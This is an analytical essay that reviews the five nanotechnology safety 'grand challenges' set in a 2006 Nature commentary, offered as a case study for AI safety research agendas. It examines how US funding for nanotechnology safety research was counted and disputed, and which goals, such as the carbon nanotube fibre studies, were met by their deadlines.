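# The 2006 nanotechnology safety "grand challenges" as a model for AI safety research agendas

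## What the 2006 commentary asked for

"Safe handling of nanotechnology" is a three-page commentary that Andrew Maynard and 13 co-authors published in *Nature* on 16 November 2006. They proposed five research goals for finding out whether the new materials of nanotechnology could harm people or the environment, and how to prevent such harm. They called these goals grand challenges, a term for broad research goals stated publicly to attract researchers and funders. All five had deadlines, ranging from 12 months to 15 years.

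AI safety researchers also publish lists of problems they hope others will solve, usually called research agendas. The last of the nanotechnology deadlines passed in 2021, so we can now check what came of one such list.

Nanotechnology means controlling matter at close to the scale of atoms. Its basic products are engineered nanomaterials, which are deliberately structured at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) to gain new properties. Carbon nanotubes, for instance, are tubes of carbon, some only about a nanometre across, that are very strong and conduct heat and electricity well. By late 2006, companies were selling more than 300 products that they described as nanotechnology, including sunscreens, clothing and food supplements.

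### Why size, shape and surface matter

The dose of an ordinary chemical is measured by mass, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Mass can mislead for very small particles, because equal masses of the same substance can differ greatly in surface area and number of particles. A gram of equal spheres has a surface area of 6/(ρd), where ρ is the density and d the diameter. Reducing the diameter from 250 nanometres to 20 multiplies the surface area by 12.5 and the number of particles by almost 2,000.

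Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2005), in *Nanotoxicology*, describe how this can affect the lungs. (Günter Oberdörster also co-wrote the *Nature* commentary.) Experimenters put titanium dioxide particles of one of those two sizes into the windpipes of rats and mice, using equal masses of each. A day later they counted neutrophils, the white blood cells that gather where tissue is inflamed. The 20-nanometre particles had caused far more inflammation, but they were also a larger dose when measured by surface area. When the researchers plotted the response against total surface area instead of mass, the results for both sizes lay on a single curve.

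Surface chemistry matters too. Heated PTFE, the plastic in non-stick coatings, gives off particles about 18 nanometres across. Breathing a low concentration of them for 15 minutes killed many rats within four hours. After the fume had aged for three minutes, the particles had clumped to more than 100 nanometres and were no longer toxic. Oberdörster and colleagues thought their surface chemistry had most likely changed in that time as well, so the result does not show the effect of size alone.

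Maynard and his co-authors used more familiar examples. Inhaled quartz particles damage the lungs, but they do less harm when thinly coated with clay. Long, thin asbestos fibres cause lung disease, but grinding them into shorter pieces makes them much less dangerous, even though their chemistry stays the same. Physical form had always mattered for inhaled dust, so it would not have been surprising if it mattered for nanomaterials too.

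The comparison with asbestos was worrying because some nanotubes, like asbestos fibres, are long, thin and durable. Early experiments in rodents found that nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas (small knots of immune cells around foreign material), but the doses were very high, and metal left over from manufacture may have caused some of the damage. In 2006 there was good reason to suspect that nanotubes were harmful, but little evidence either way.

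### The worries of 2004 to 2006

Federal work on nanotechnology in the United States comes under the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which began in 2001. According to the NNI's *Nanotechnology 101*, the initiative does not fund research, and the budget it reports is the sum of what its member agencies spend. That sum was over $1 billion in 2006, and the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* lists the latest request as $1.45 billion.

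According to Maynard's July 2006 report, *Nanotechnology*, the NNI had named environmental, health and safety (EHS) research as a goal but could not make any agency fund it.

Concern had been building for about two years by then. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on the uncertainties of nanotechnology. The background paper for the House Science Committee's hearing of 21 September 2006, *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology*, lists the Royal Society among those urging precaution until more research was done, especially for uses that deliberately release nanoparticles, such as cleaning polluted groundwater. The same paper cites the consultancy Lux Research, which found that some large companies were avoiding nanotechnology for fear of liability or testing costs. Smaller companies could not afford the safety data their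 customers had begun to request.

The agencies had promised a list of research priorities by the spring, but it reached the committee at about six o'clock the evening before the hearing. It listed research needs without ranking them and gave further prioritization as a next step. Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat, called it "a very juvenile piece of work". Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, said that the government was on the right path but "sauntering down it", a remark that Maynard and his co-authors quoted two months later.

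### Who wrote it, and what they argued

The 14 authors came from universities, government and industry in the United States and Europe. Maynard, a physicist who specialised in fine airborne particles, had worked for the British and then the US workplace-safety agencies. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Scientists Set Five Grand Challenges for Nanotechnology Risk Research* (2006) records that he had also co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology risks. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, and the Pew Charitable Trusts had launched the project in 2005. As its chief science advisor, Maynard was now an outside critic of a system he had helped to run.

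The 2006 commentary supported the development of nanotechnology. It said that fears about the technology might be exaggerated but were "not necessarily unfounded". Its main complaint was that patents, grants and product development reward people for making new things, while research into risk gets low priority. Without intervention, it argued, science would not produce the safety knowledge in time. It predicted three kinds of damage: illness among people who make or use the materials, a loss of public confidence, and a fear of lawsuits that would put off investors and insurers.

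The public could lose confidence in nanotechnology even if the materials were harmless. Earlier in 2006, a German company had recalled Magic Nano, a spray sealant for glass and tiles, after users reported breathing problems, some serious enough to need hospital treatment. The spray later appeared to contain no nanoparticles, but newspapers kept citing the case as a nanotechnology scare.

The commentary gives no data to support its claim about incentives, but Maynard's July report has some. The project's inventory of risk research included 24 studies on the lungs and none on the gut, although companies were selling nanomaterials for people to eat. Maynard asked whether anyone had weighed the risks, or whether lung toxicologists were just more active in the field. The inventory is not enough to tell, and it was incomplete because several agencies had been slow to share information. Still, one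 would expect such a gap if nobody was directing the research.

The remedy was more targeted research, which is commissioned to answer a stated question. In exploratory research, by contrast, investigators choose their own questions within the bounds of a programme. Maynard (2007), in *Research Needs and Priorities Related to the Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects*, his comments to a federal meeting that January, gave the example of a disposable respirator. To learn whether it stops nanoparticles, a government could distribute $40 million among researchers and hope that one of them found out, or it could pay for a test of the respirator.

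Arden Bement, who directed the National Science Foundation, which had the largest share of the reported safety spending, took a different view. He told the House Science Committee that regulators' decisions would depend on the broad fundamental research his agency supported, and that he knew of no person or small group clever enough to identify all the risks and set priorities. Maynard replied by describing opening a jar of powdered calcium supplement, a product then on sale. A plume rises, some powder lands on the hands, the user drinks some, and what is left goes down the drain. This raises questions about whether the particles harm the lungs or pass through skin, and what happens to them in the gut or in a river. Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006) describes him doing this in front of an audience and telling them that nobody knew whether the powder was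 safe to breathe.

Maynard's argument is stronger where the research question is already clear, but Bement's point holds better for mechanisms of toxicity, where researchers may not yet know what to ask. Maynard conceded that exploratory work is useful, and his July report recommended funding it alongside targeted research.

### The five challenges

The table converts each deadline to a calendar year, counting from November 2006.

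| Challenge | Part | Time allowed | Year due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruments to measure exposure | Universal aerosol sampler, on the market | 3 years | 2009 |
| | Instruments to track nanomaterials in water | 5 years | 2011 |
| | "Smart" sensors that also indicate potential harm | 10 years | 2016 |
| 2. Methods to test toxicity | International agreement on a set of in vitro screening tests | 2 years | 2008 |
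| | Validation of those tests | 5 years | 2011 |
| | Systematic study of fibre-shaped nanomaterials | 5 years | 2011 |
| | Validated alternatives to animal tests | 15 years | 2021 |
| 3. Models to predict impact | Models of behaviour in the environment | 10 years | 2016 |
| | Models of behaviour in the body | 10 years | 2016 |
| | Use of the models to design safer materials | 10 years | 2016 |
| 4. Assessment over the whole life of a product | Systems covering manufacture, use and disposal | 5 years | 2011 |
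| 5. Strategic research programmes | Collaboration, communication and international coordination | 12 months | 2007 |

Some accounts give later target years. Technology Law Source (2006), a law blog whose writer reported on the launch event, lists 2010 for the air sampler, 2012 for the water instruments and 2022 for the alternatives to animal tests. Each is one year later than the year reached by counting from the commentary's publication.

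Nobody knew whether the danger of airborne nanomaterials depended on their number, surface area, mass or something else. The commentary therefore asked for a cheap, portable aerosol sampler that would log the first three at once. If toxicologists later settled on the right measure, they could use these records to reinterpret old exposures. The commentary also asked for smart sensors that would warn of likely harm directly, for instance by detecting whether particles could generate reactive oxygen species, which are molecules that damage cells.

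Engineered nanomaterials come in so many sizes, shapes and coatings that laboratories needed fast in vitro screening tests, which use cells or tissue outside the body. The commentary added the condition that standard particle samples be available worldwide. Without these, two laboratories could disagree merely because they had tested different powders. Tests in live animals would remain the most informative for the time being, but the commentary called for replacing them in the long run, for reasons of both cost and ethics.

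The third challenge asked for models that would let scientists estimate how a new material would behave before it was in wide use. One set would track nanomaterials through the environment, and another would track them through the body, from the dose a person receives to how the body clears it, with estimates for especially susceptible people. Engineers could then use both sets to suppress a material's hazardous properties or to make it become benign after disposal.

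The fourth challenge took up only a short paragraph. The fifth concerned organisation: interdisciplinary research centres, partnerships between government and industry, summaries of the science for non-specialists, and ways for countries to share what they learn.

### What the commentary left out

A deadline helps only if people can tell whether someone has met it, and some of the goals are much easier to check than others. The sampler is the best specified, since anyone in 2009 could have looked in suppliers' catalogues for a portable, affordable instrument that recorded the three quantities. International agreement on a set of tests is also fairly easy to check. The predictive models are harder, because the commentary asked for validated models without saying how accurate they had to be. It also asked for "robust systems" for life-cycle assessment without giving a test of robustness. The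 fibre goal is a systematic investigation, which researchers could complete without deciding whether the fibres are toxic. Technology Law Source reported the goal as a final answer on fibre toxicity, which the commentary did not ask for.

Safer design depends on the predictive models, but both have the same ten-year deadline, which leaves no time to use the models in the designs.

The authors also did not rank the five challenges. The years in the table show when each result was due, not how much it mattered. The authors gave some hints of priority when they called for the fibre study "as a matter of urgency" and said that workers urgently needed samplers. According to Technology Law Source, Maynard also told the launch audience that the research programmes had to be in place within a year for the rest of the timetable to hold. But a funder with money for only two of the challenges would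 not have learned from the commentary which two to choose.

The commentary contains no budget either, and people in that first audience asked about the cost. It also names no agency or company to do the work, which is understandable because its authors came from several countries, addressed researchers everywhere, and said they could not set the international agenda on their own.

Boehlert and Gordon were more enthusiastic in *Committee Calls For Implementation of New Nanotechnology Report* (2006), a joint statement issued the day before the commentary was published. They called the commentary a potential landmark and described its contents as "prioritized". They then asked the White House and the agencies to write a plan and budget for carrying it out, so even its warmest supporters in Congress thought someone else still had to write the plan.

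Maynard agreed, telling the January 2007 meeting that the five challenges "do not in themselves constitute a robust strategic research plan". He said that a plan needs to show where the field is, what its goals are and how it will reach them. He pointed to his project's inventories of products and research for the first, the *Nature* commentary for the second and his July report for the third.

That report has most of what the commentary lacks. Maynard collected the research needs identified in nine earlier documents, sorted them into 11 categories and rated their priority year by year for a decade, putting materials already in use first. He listed tasks for the next two years, assigned most of them to one of four lead agencies (the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Institutes of Health, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and the National Institute of Standards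 and Technology) and estimated how much money each agency would need, about $100 million in all. He also wanted a new interagency group with the authority to set the agenda and secure the money, which would have made up for the NNI's weakness.

The phrase "prioritized and funded" fits the nanotechnology agenda only if the two documents are taken together, and even then "funded" overstates it, because the July report just estimates costs. Fourteen scientists put their names to the goals, but Maynard described the ranking, costs and division of labour as one scientist's personal perspective, and they applied only to the US government. The costs and division of labour covered two years. The ranking covered ten, but Maynard thought his priorities beyond 2010 were probably too speculative for a long-term plan, and he left later spending to whatever framework the government adopted. Neither document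 fully costed the smart sensors, predictive models and alternatives to animal testing, which were due between 2016 and 2021.

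## What happened to public funding for nanotechnology safety research

In his July 2006 report, Maynard asked the US government to spend at least $100 million over two years on targeted research. His estimates were $46 million for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), $24 million for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), $20 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), $9 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and $7 million for work shared by several agencies. This came to about $50 million a year, roughly five times what he believed the government was spending.

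The plan would also have changed who led the research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the National Science Foundation (NSF) accounted for 56% of the safety spending that agencies reported for 2006. NSF would have led none of the tasks Maynard proposed. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which reported $3.8 million in safety spending, would have received about $23 million a year.

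By April 2008, Maynard wanted more money for safety research. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, his testimony on a draft bill to renew the law behind the NNI, Maynard (2008) asked Congress to reserve at least 10% of the federal nanotechnology budget for it. At least $50 million a year would go to targeted work, and the rest would pay for exploratory research within a strategic programme. On the 2006 budget of about $1.3 billion, 10% would have been $130 million, so exploratory research would have received the larger part. Maynard had supported the $50 million figure with a costed list of tasks, but he gave no similar calculation for the 10%.

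### The dispute over the 2006 figures

The size of the increase Maynard was asking for depended on what counted as safety research. Officials at first put the government's spending at $100 million a year. In 2005 they published a stricter estimate of $38.5 million for fiscal 2006, without details of the projects included. Maynard reported that the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' inventory showed about $11 million in 2005 for "highly relevant" research, meaning studies aimed specifically at the risks of engineered nanomaterials. Including all research with some bearing on risk brought the total to $30.6 million.

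Most of the gap came from NSF. The official estimate credited it with $24 million. The project agreed that $19 million was relevant in some way, but classed only $2.5 million as highly relevant. For NIH and the Department of Defense, the two counts were almost the same. The disagreement over numbers was therefore largely the one Maynard was already having with NSF's director, Arden Bement, about exploratory research. The agency funding a study of how small particles interact with cells may consider it safety research, while someone who needs to know whether a particular powder is safe to breathe may consider it basic science.

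In February 2008 the NNI published a research strategy with a list of 246 projects, and put federal spending on risk-related research at $68 million for 2006. Outsiders could now check the projects, although the list gave no funding for each one. Maynard sorted them into four grades using their published abstracts:

- High: all or most of the work is explicitly about the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology.
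- Substantial: the work is about applications or basic science, but has substantial and explicit relevance to risk.
- Some: the work is about applications or basic science and may produce useful safety data along the way, as when researchers test a new treatment.
- Marginal: the work informs the study of risk only slightly, as a new microscopy technique might.

He put 62 projects in the top grade and estimated their funding at $12.8 million. He thought the NNI was right to list all 246, since each had some relevance, but said that without any indication of how relevant each project was, the $68 million figure was "highly misleading".

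The official list was broad. It included several cancer research centres, which Maynard put in the third grade, and the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which he put in the lowest. But some of his choices are debatable. The second-largest grant in his top grade went to a university programme on "border asthma", perhaps because he also counted research that applied to nanoparticles from any source. He gives no amount for nearly a quarter of the entries in that grade, so the total is a rough estimate.

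GAO examined a different, narrower set of projects, the 119 that the five main agencies had reported in the budget as primarily about risk. Its staff read project abstracts and grant applications, discussed doubtful cases with the agencies, and concluded that 22 projects, worth about $7 million, did not belong. Many of these used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. According to GAO, officials had put them under safety because no other budget category fitted better, and nobody had told agencies how to divide a project between categories. NIH left its work on delivering drugs with nanomaterials out of its safety total because safety was not the main purpose, even though the work would also show how the materials interact with cells.

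| Count for 2006 | $ million |
|---|---|
| NNI, projects listed in the 2008 strategy | 68 |
| NNI, research reported in the budget as primarily about risk | 37.7 |
| The same, less the projects GAO rejected | about 31 |
| Maynard, strategy list, high relevance | 12.8 |
| Maynard, strategy list, high or substantial relevance | 28.9 |
| Maynard, wider inventory, high relevance | 20.4 |
| Maynard, wider inventory, high or substantial relevance | 37.8 |

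The wider inventory included projects that the NNI had missed. With those added, Maynard's two upper grades total almost exactly the official budget figure, though the two totals cover some different projects. I therefore read the dispute as evidence that agencies used a loose definition and kept poor records, not that they hid or invented spending. Even the highest of the narrower counts was well below $50 million, so Maynard's case for more money did not depend on his $12.8 million figure being right.

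His comparison with Europe did depend on which US figure he used. He estimated that European governments and the European Union had spent $23.6 million on highly relevant research in 2006, including $12.6 million from the EU itself. That is nearly twice the $12.8 million from the US strategy list, the comparison he used in the summary of his testimony, but only about 16% more than the $20.4 million from his wider inventory. However, the European estimate also came from an official list, so a wider search might have raised it too.

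### Spending after 2006

The table below shows the funding agencies reported through the NNI as environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. The last column shows roughly what a 10% floor would have required.

| Fiscal year | Reported EHS spending ($ million) | Share of nanotechnology total | 10% of total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | about 3% | 130 |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3.4% | 140 |
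| 2009 (without stimulus money) | 74.5 | 4.4% | 170 |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 4.7% | 190 |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 7.4% | 160 |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 6.5% | 160 |

Reported spending tripled between 2006 and 2013, though some of it was still misclassified. In a later review, GAO found that 18% of the 2010 projects it examined were not clearly directed at risk, and that agencies did not always report comparable data. The share of projects misclassified in 2006 was also 18% (22 of 119). If agencies misclassified projects at about the same rate in both years, the totals were too high throughout, but most of the growth was real.

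It is harder to tell whether the government ever spent $50 million a year on targeted research. Total EHS spending passed that level between 2007 and 2009, but the total includes exploratory work, which the budget figures do not list separately. EHS spending never reached 10% in these years, and came closest in 2013, when it was about $40 million short.

The rise in safety research's share also overstates the increase in spending, because total federal nanotechnology funding fell after 2010. Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) reports that this total peaked at $1.9 billion that year. If it had stayed at that level, the $115.1 million spent on safety in 2013 would have been about 6% of the total instead of 7.4%. The smaller total therefore accounts for about half of the rise in share since 2010.

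More recent budgets use a category called "responsible development". The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives $53.9 million for 2024, or 2.4% of the total, and an estimated $49.1 million for 2025. The administration requested $15.5 million for 2026, about 1%. These amounts are not directly comparable with the earlier series. The old category covered research whose primary purpose was to understand and address risks to health and the environment, while the new one corresponds to a broader goal of developing nanotechnology responsibly. The total also now includes some NASA work that earlier reports left out.

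NIOSH offers a better comparison because it reported all its nanotechnology research as safety research in 2006 and as responsible development in 2024. Its spending rose from $3.8 million to $10.5 million, still less than half the yearly amount in Maynard's plan, even before inflation. The 2026 budget request includes no nanotechnology funding for NIOSH. EPA, which had reported 82% of its nanotechnology research as safety research, went from $3.7 million to $4.3 million, an increase well below inflation. Congress does not have to follow a budget request, but the administration proposed cutting responsible development by 68% from the 2025 estimate, compared with 32% for nanotechnology as a whole.

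### Federal strategies and the fifth challenge

The strategic research programmes of the fifth grand challenge were due by November 2007. Federal agencies were already working on a strategy when the 2006 commentary appeared. In September 2006 they had listed 75 research needs in five categories, and in August 2007 they reduced these to five priorities in each category. They released the strategy in February 2008, about three months after the commentary's deadline.

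GAO, which finished its audit that same month, called the process for setting priorities reasonable and the coordination between agencies generally effective. Officials told its auditors that regular meetings had led to shared grants and workshops. But GAO did not ask whether the priorities reflected a scientific consensus, so its approval is little evidence that agencies were funding the right research. Maynard's inventory had already given reason to doubt that they were. Carbon was used in 34% of the consumer products in his comparison and silver in 30%, but in 2006 carbon received most of the money spent on six common types of nanomaterial, and silver received far less.

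In his April 2008 testimony, Maynard argued that a strategy had to do more than rank research needs. He said it had to start from what regulators needed to know and by when, then work back to the research required, the agency responsible and the source of funding. That December, a National Research Council committee similarly criticized the federal strategy for lacking clear goals and a plan to achieve them. Agencies published a new strategy in 2011 and updated it in 2024.

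Congress never enacted the proposal for a coordinator with the power to arrange funding across agencies. Maynard wanted one partly because NIOSH and EPA were overstretched and two regulators, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, had no listed budget for nanotechnology safety research. GAO thought such a top-down system would be hard to fit to the way Congress funds research, because each agency receives its own appropriation.

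The 2008 bill, which did not become law, would have made a coordinator responsible for the strategy and, in the draft Maynard discussed, for the 10% floor. According to the Congressional Research Service, later Congresses saw further attempts to renew the nanotechnology law, but none had been enacted by the end of 2015. Each agency still sets its own nanotechnology budget with the White House and Congress, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

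The international part of the challenge had a better start. Before the commentary was published, the National Nanotechnology Initiative reported that the United States was leading a group on health and safety standards at the International Organization for Standardization, and that US agencies planned a joint call for research proposals with the European Union in 2007. Partnerships between government and industry developed more slowly. In 2008 Maynard was still recommending a jointly funded research body like the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle manufacturers fund to study air pollution.

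The fifth challenge was partly met. Agencies coordinated their work and eventually wrote strategies, but without the central authority that Maynard thought a strategy needed.

### Did the commentary increase funding?

Some of the increase was planned before the commentary came out. In July 2006 the National Nanotechnology Initiative listed about $44 million for environmental, health and safety research in its 2007 budget, up from the $38.5 million requested for 2006. The White House also expected EPA's funding in this area to almost double. Fiscal 2007 began six weeks before the commentary was published. Agencies ended up reporting $48.3 million for the year, so even if the commentary caused all the funding above the plan, it added only about $4 million.

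The 2006 grand challenges had more time to influence the larger increases after 2007, but so did many other things. In 2005, Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, had proposed spending at least $100 million a year on risk research, twice what Maynard asked for in 2006. Also in 2005, agencies had agreed to report safety spending separately because of growing concern about risks. Reviews by the National Research Council and the President's science advisers found that assessing those risks rigorously would take more research. By the time of the Congressional Research Service (2009) report on nanotechnology safety, the people and organisations involved generally agreed that both real and perceived dangers needed attention. Congress also held several hearings, at which Maynard was a witness.

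The commentary is an unlikely source for the funding targets, since it contained no budget. Maynard cited it in his 2008 testimony only in a footnote about how nanomaterials might cause harm, and he referred to his July 2006 report for the $50 million a year. The phrase "grand challenge" also does little to help trace the commentary's influence, because the NNI had used it since 2000 for nine goals of its own, all about applications of nanotechnology.

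The commentary may still have helped to persuade officials who were already under pressure. Fourteen scientists writing in *Nature* may have carried more weight than one critic in Washington, and Boehlert and Gordon asked the administration to act on the scientists' proposals. But showing that the commentary changed a budget would require more direct evidence, such as an official crediting it with a funding decision.

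The influence of the inventory of risk research is easier to trace. GAO noted that the Wilson Center had questioned the accuracy of the government's figures, and GAO's auditors then found errors in them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members include most rich countries, based its own database of nanotechnology safety research on the inventory and adopted its method of grading projects by relevance.

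## Which of the scientific goals were met

The first four challenges contained 11 scientific goals with deadlines. Researchers met one of them on time, the investigation of fibre-shaped nanomaterials, at least for carbon nanotubes. They made some progress on assessing products over their whole life and missed most of the others, several by years.

In 2016 Maynard and Robert Aitken, another of the 14 authors, published a personal assessment of the first decade. David Warheit, also one of the 14, summarised it in *Hazard and risk assessment strategies for nanoparticle exposures* (2018). By Warheit's account, governments had set up and funded important research programmes and scientists had published many studies of hazards and life cycles, but there had been little significant progress on instruments or predictive models.

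All three men had helped to write the goals, and a count of publications measures only how active a field is. The table therefore lists what existed when each deadline passed, or at the nearest date with good evidence.

| Goal | Year due | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Universal aerosol sampler | 2009 | Separate instruments for each quantity, but still no combined device in 2016 |
| Instruments to track nanomaterials in water | 2011 | Little progress by 2016 |
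| Smart sensors | 2016 | No agreement on which properties best predict harm |
| Agreed set of in vitro tests | 2008 | Still no common study protocols in 2016 |
| Validation of those tests | 2011 | Warheit still calling for it in 2018 |
| Study of fibre-shaped nanomaterials | 2011 | Evidence from 2008 that long nanotubes act like asbestos in mice |
| Alternatives to animal tests | 2021 | Early designs, with many hurdles left, in 2018 |
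| Models of behaviour in the environment and the body (two goals) | 2016 | Little progress |
| Safer design using those models | 2016 | No adequate models to design with |
| Life-cycle assessment | 2011 | A voluntary framework from 2007, often dependent on estimated exposures |

### Instruments

The aerosol sampler was the easiest goal to check and one of the first to be missed. Maynard and Aitken explained the difficulty in a journal article five months after the commentary appeared, and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies summarised their article in *New Methods & Tools Needed to Measure Exposure to Airborne Nanomaterials* (2007). Stand-alone instruments could already measure particle number, surface area or mass, but it was hard to combine all three measurements in one cheap device that a worker could wear. Nine years later, NIOSH scientists Schulte, Roth and colleagues wrote in their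 review, *Taking stock of the occupational safety and health challenges of nanotechnology* (2016), that such a device "remains elusive".

Factory air contains nanoparticles from diesel exhaust and other sources, and many instruments cannot distinguish these from the product. Even a sampler built exactly as the commentary described would not have solved this problem. Investigators therefore learned to combine methods. In NIOSH's procedure, for example, they survey individual tasks with particle counters and then examine filter samples under an electron microscope. This gives useful measurements but requires several instruments and a laboratory.

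The smart sensors depended on unfinished toxicology. A sensor can warn of harm only if its designers know what to measure, and Schulte and colleagues reported that the best measures were still unknown and probably differed between materials and diseases. For water, *After a decade, have we been naive* (Markus, Domingos and colleagues, 2017) proposed new goals that emphasised analytical tools and standard sampling methods.

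### The fibre question

The main worry about fibre-shaped nanomaterials was mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs that can appear 30 to 40 years after someone inhales asbestos. In May 2008, three and a half years before the deadline, Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh published an experiment on whether carbon nanotubes might cause it. Donaldson and three collaborators on the experiment (Maynard, Anthony Seaton and Vicki Stone) had also co-written the 2006 commentary.

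Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009) describe the design in *Mesothelioma*. The researchers injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavity of each mouse. They used four samples of multi-walled nanotubes, which are tubes nested inside one another. Two were long, one was short and one was tangled. For comparison they used long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres and carbon black, a carbon powder. After 24 hours and after seven days, they checked fluid from the cavity for inflammation and examined the diaphragm. Only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation and granulomas.

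The comparison samples pointed to length as the cause. Neither the short asbestos nor the carbon black produced the reaction, even though the short asbestos was the same type of mineral as the long asbestos and carbon black consists of the same element as nanotubes.

The Edinburgh group could move quickly because asbestos researchers had already developed a theory it could test. Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues call this theory the most robust in particle toxicology in *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* (2010). A dangerous fibre is thin enough to reach the deep lung, too long for the body to clear and durable enough to stay there. Macrophages, the cells that normally engulf particles, cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, and their failed attempts cause inflammation. The fibre's chemistry matters mainly because it affects how long the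 fibre lasts.

This theory predicted which nanotubes would be harmful, and asbestos provided a known hazard for comparison. Toxicologists also had a suitable test, since they had used the lining of the abdomen as a stand-in for the lining of the chest for about 30 years. Short or tangled nanotubes had not behaved like asbestos, so manufacturers might avoid this hazard by changing the shape of their nanotubes. That is a simple form of the safer design in the third challenge, and it did not need a general predictive model.

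The experiment lasted a week, so it could not show whether nanotubes cause cancer, and injecting them bypassed the lungs. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Carbon Nanotubes That Look Like Asbestos, Behave Like Asbestos* (2008), Donaldson said that nobody yet knew whether people would inhale nanotubes or whether the tubes could travel to the lining of the chest. He also warned that short nanotubes might damage the lungs in other ways.

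Other groups soon looked for tumours. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* (2009) compares their experiments. Takagi and colleagues found mesothelioma in mice, but they used animals bred to be prone to cancer and a dose 60 times that of the Edinburgh study. Sakamoto and colleagues found it in rats at a lower dose. Muller and colleagues injected rats with up to 20 milligrams of very short nanotubes and saw no mesothelioma after two years, as the asbestos theory would predict.

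The evidence was not entirely consistent. In Sakamoto's experiment, according to Jaurand and colleagues, six of the seven rats given nanotubes developed mesothelioma within a year, but none of the seven given asbestos did. Still, by 2009 researchers had studied the question enough to meet the commentary's goal for nanotubes. The goal also covered nanowires and other nanofibres, for which there was less evidence.

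Later work filled some of the gaps. In the rat study *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* (2014), 40 to 100% of the animals in each nanotube group developed tumours. The researchers said their data could not be used for risk assessment because they did not know how much a rat would have to inhale for a harmful dose to reach the lining of the chest. *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* (2021) describes an experiment closer to real exposure, in which researchers delivered nanotubes into rats' lungs through the windpipe and 16% of the animals developed mesothelioma after about two years.

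### From mouse study to exposure limit

In 2013 NIOSH recommended that employers keep carbon nanotubes and nanofibres below 1 microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour day. NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013) bases this limit on inflammation and scarring in the lungs, not on mesothelioma. NIOSH reviewed 54 animal studies, of which 44 found inflammation and 25 found scarring. The asbestos result from the 2008 experiment added to the concern, but NIOSH calculated the limit from a broader body of research.

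The limit also depended on the neglected instruments. NIOSH chose 1 microgram because laboratories could not reliably measure less. Its 2010 draft had proposed 7 micrograms for the same reason, before measurement methods improved. Even at 1 microgram, NIOSH's upper estimates were that 0.5 to 16% of workers exposed for a working lifetime would develop early, mild lung effects.

The recommendation was not legally binding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets the legal limits, had none for nanotubes in 2013. NIOSH feared that employers would apply the limit for graphite, which was 5,000 times higher than the recommended limit for nanotubes.

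In October 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified MWCNT-7, the carbon nanotube product that Takagi and Sakamoto had both used, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. IARC's experts decided that they could not classify any other carbon nanotubes. IARC's *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017) explains that there were no studies of cancer in exposed people, so the decision relied mainly on animal experiments. Many studies had examined mechanisms, but their nanotubes, procedures and measures of harm differed so much that IARC found them uninformative about any specific type.

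Maynard called the 2008 experiment "exactly the kind of strategic, highly focused research needed". He also pointed out that none of the research needs in the US federal strategy addressed the question it tested. British funders paid for the work. The experiment is good evidence for asking narrow questions, but weaker evidence that publishing a list of goals attracts new people to them, because scientists had worried about long nanotubes for over a decade and four of the people who set the challenge helped to answer it.

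Maynard's respirator example, from January 2007, had a similar outcome, although it was not one of the grand challenges. Schulte and colleagues cite tests published in 2008 in which two common types of disposable respirator typically stopped more than 95% of nanoparticles. The filters worked better as particle size fell below 30 nanometres. As with the fibres, researchers knew what to test and what would count as a good result.

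### Many papers, few usable results

Most toxicology was not like this. Harald Krug reviewed the literature on nanomaterial safety from 2000 to 2014, selecting more than 10,000 publications and assessing over 6,000 of them. According to Warheit, Krug found that many, if not most, did not adequately describe the material they tested. If a paper does not give the size, coating or purity of its particles, other scientists cannot repeat the experiment or tell which property caused the effect.

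Krug also found that many researchers put a large dose directly into an animal's lungs at once, which can cause inflammation with almost any particle. Others reported an effect specific to nanoparticles when the material had dissolved and released toxic metal. Warheit adds that cell experiments were often short and used doses far above realistic exposures. In his view, such studies provide little information about the hazard to people.

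Better studies are expensive. Warheit estimates that a single two-year chronic inhalation study in rats costs about $2 million. All the safety research funding that US agencies reported for 2013, their highest total for those years, would have paid for fewer than 60 such studies. There are also many materials to test, since carbon alone comes in many nanoscale forms, and each can vary in length, coating and purity.

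Even a careful study can be hard to interpret. Warheit describes a 13-week experiment in which rats breathed carbon nanofibres at three concentrations, the lowest of which was 540 times the NIOSH limit. At the middle concentration, tissue samples showed minimal inflammation, but lung fluid and cell growth were no different from those of unexposed rats. The investigators argued that toxicologists should weigh all the results together before declaring a level safe.

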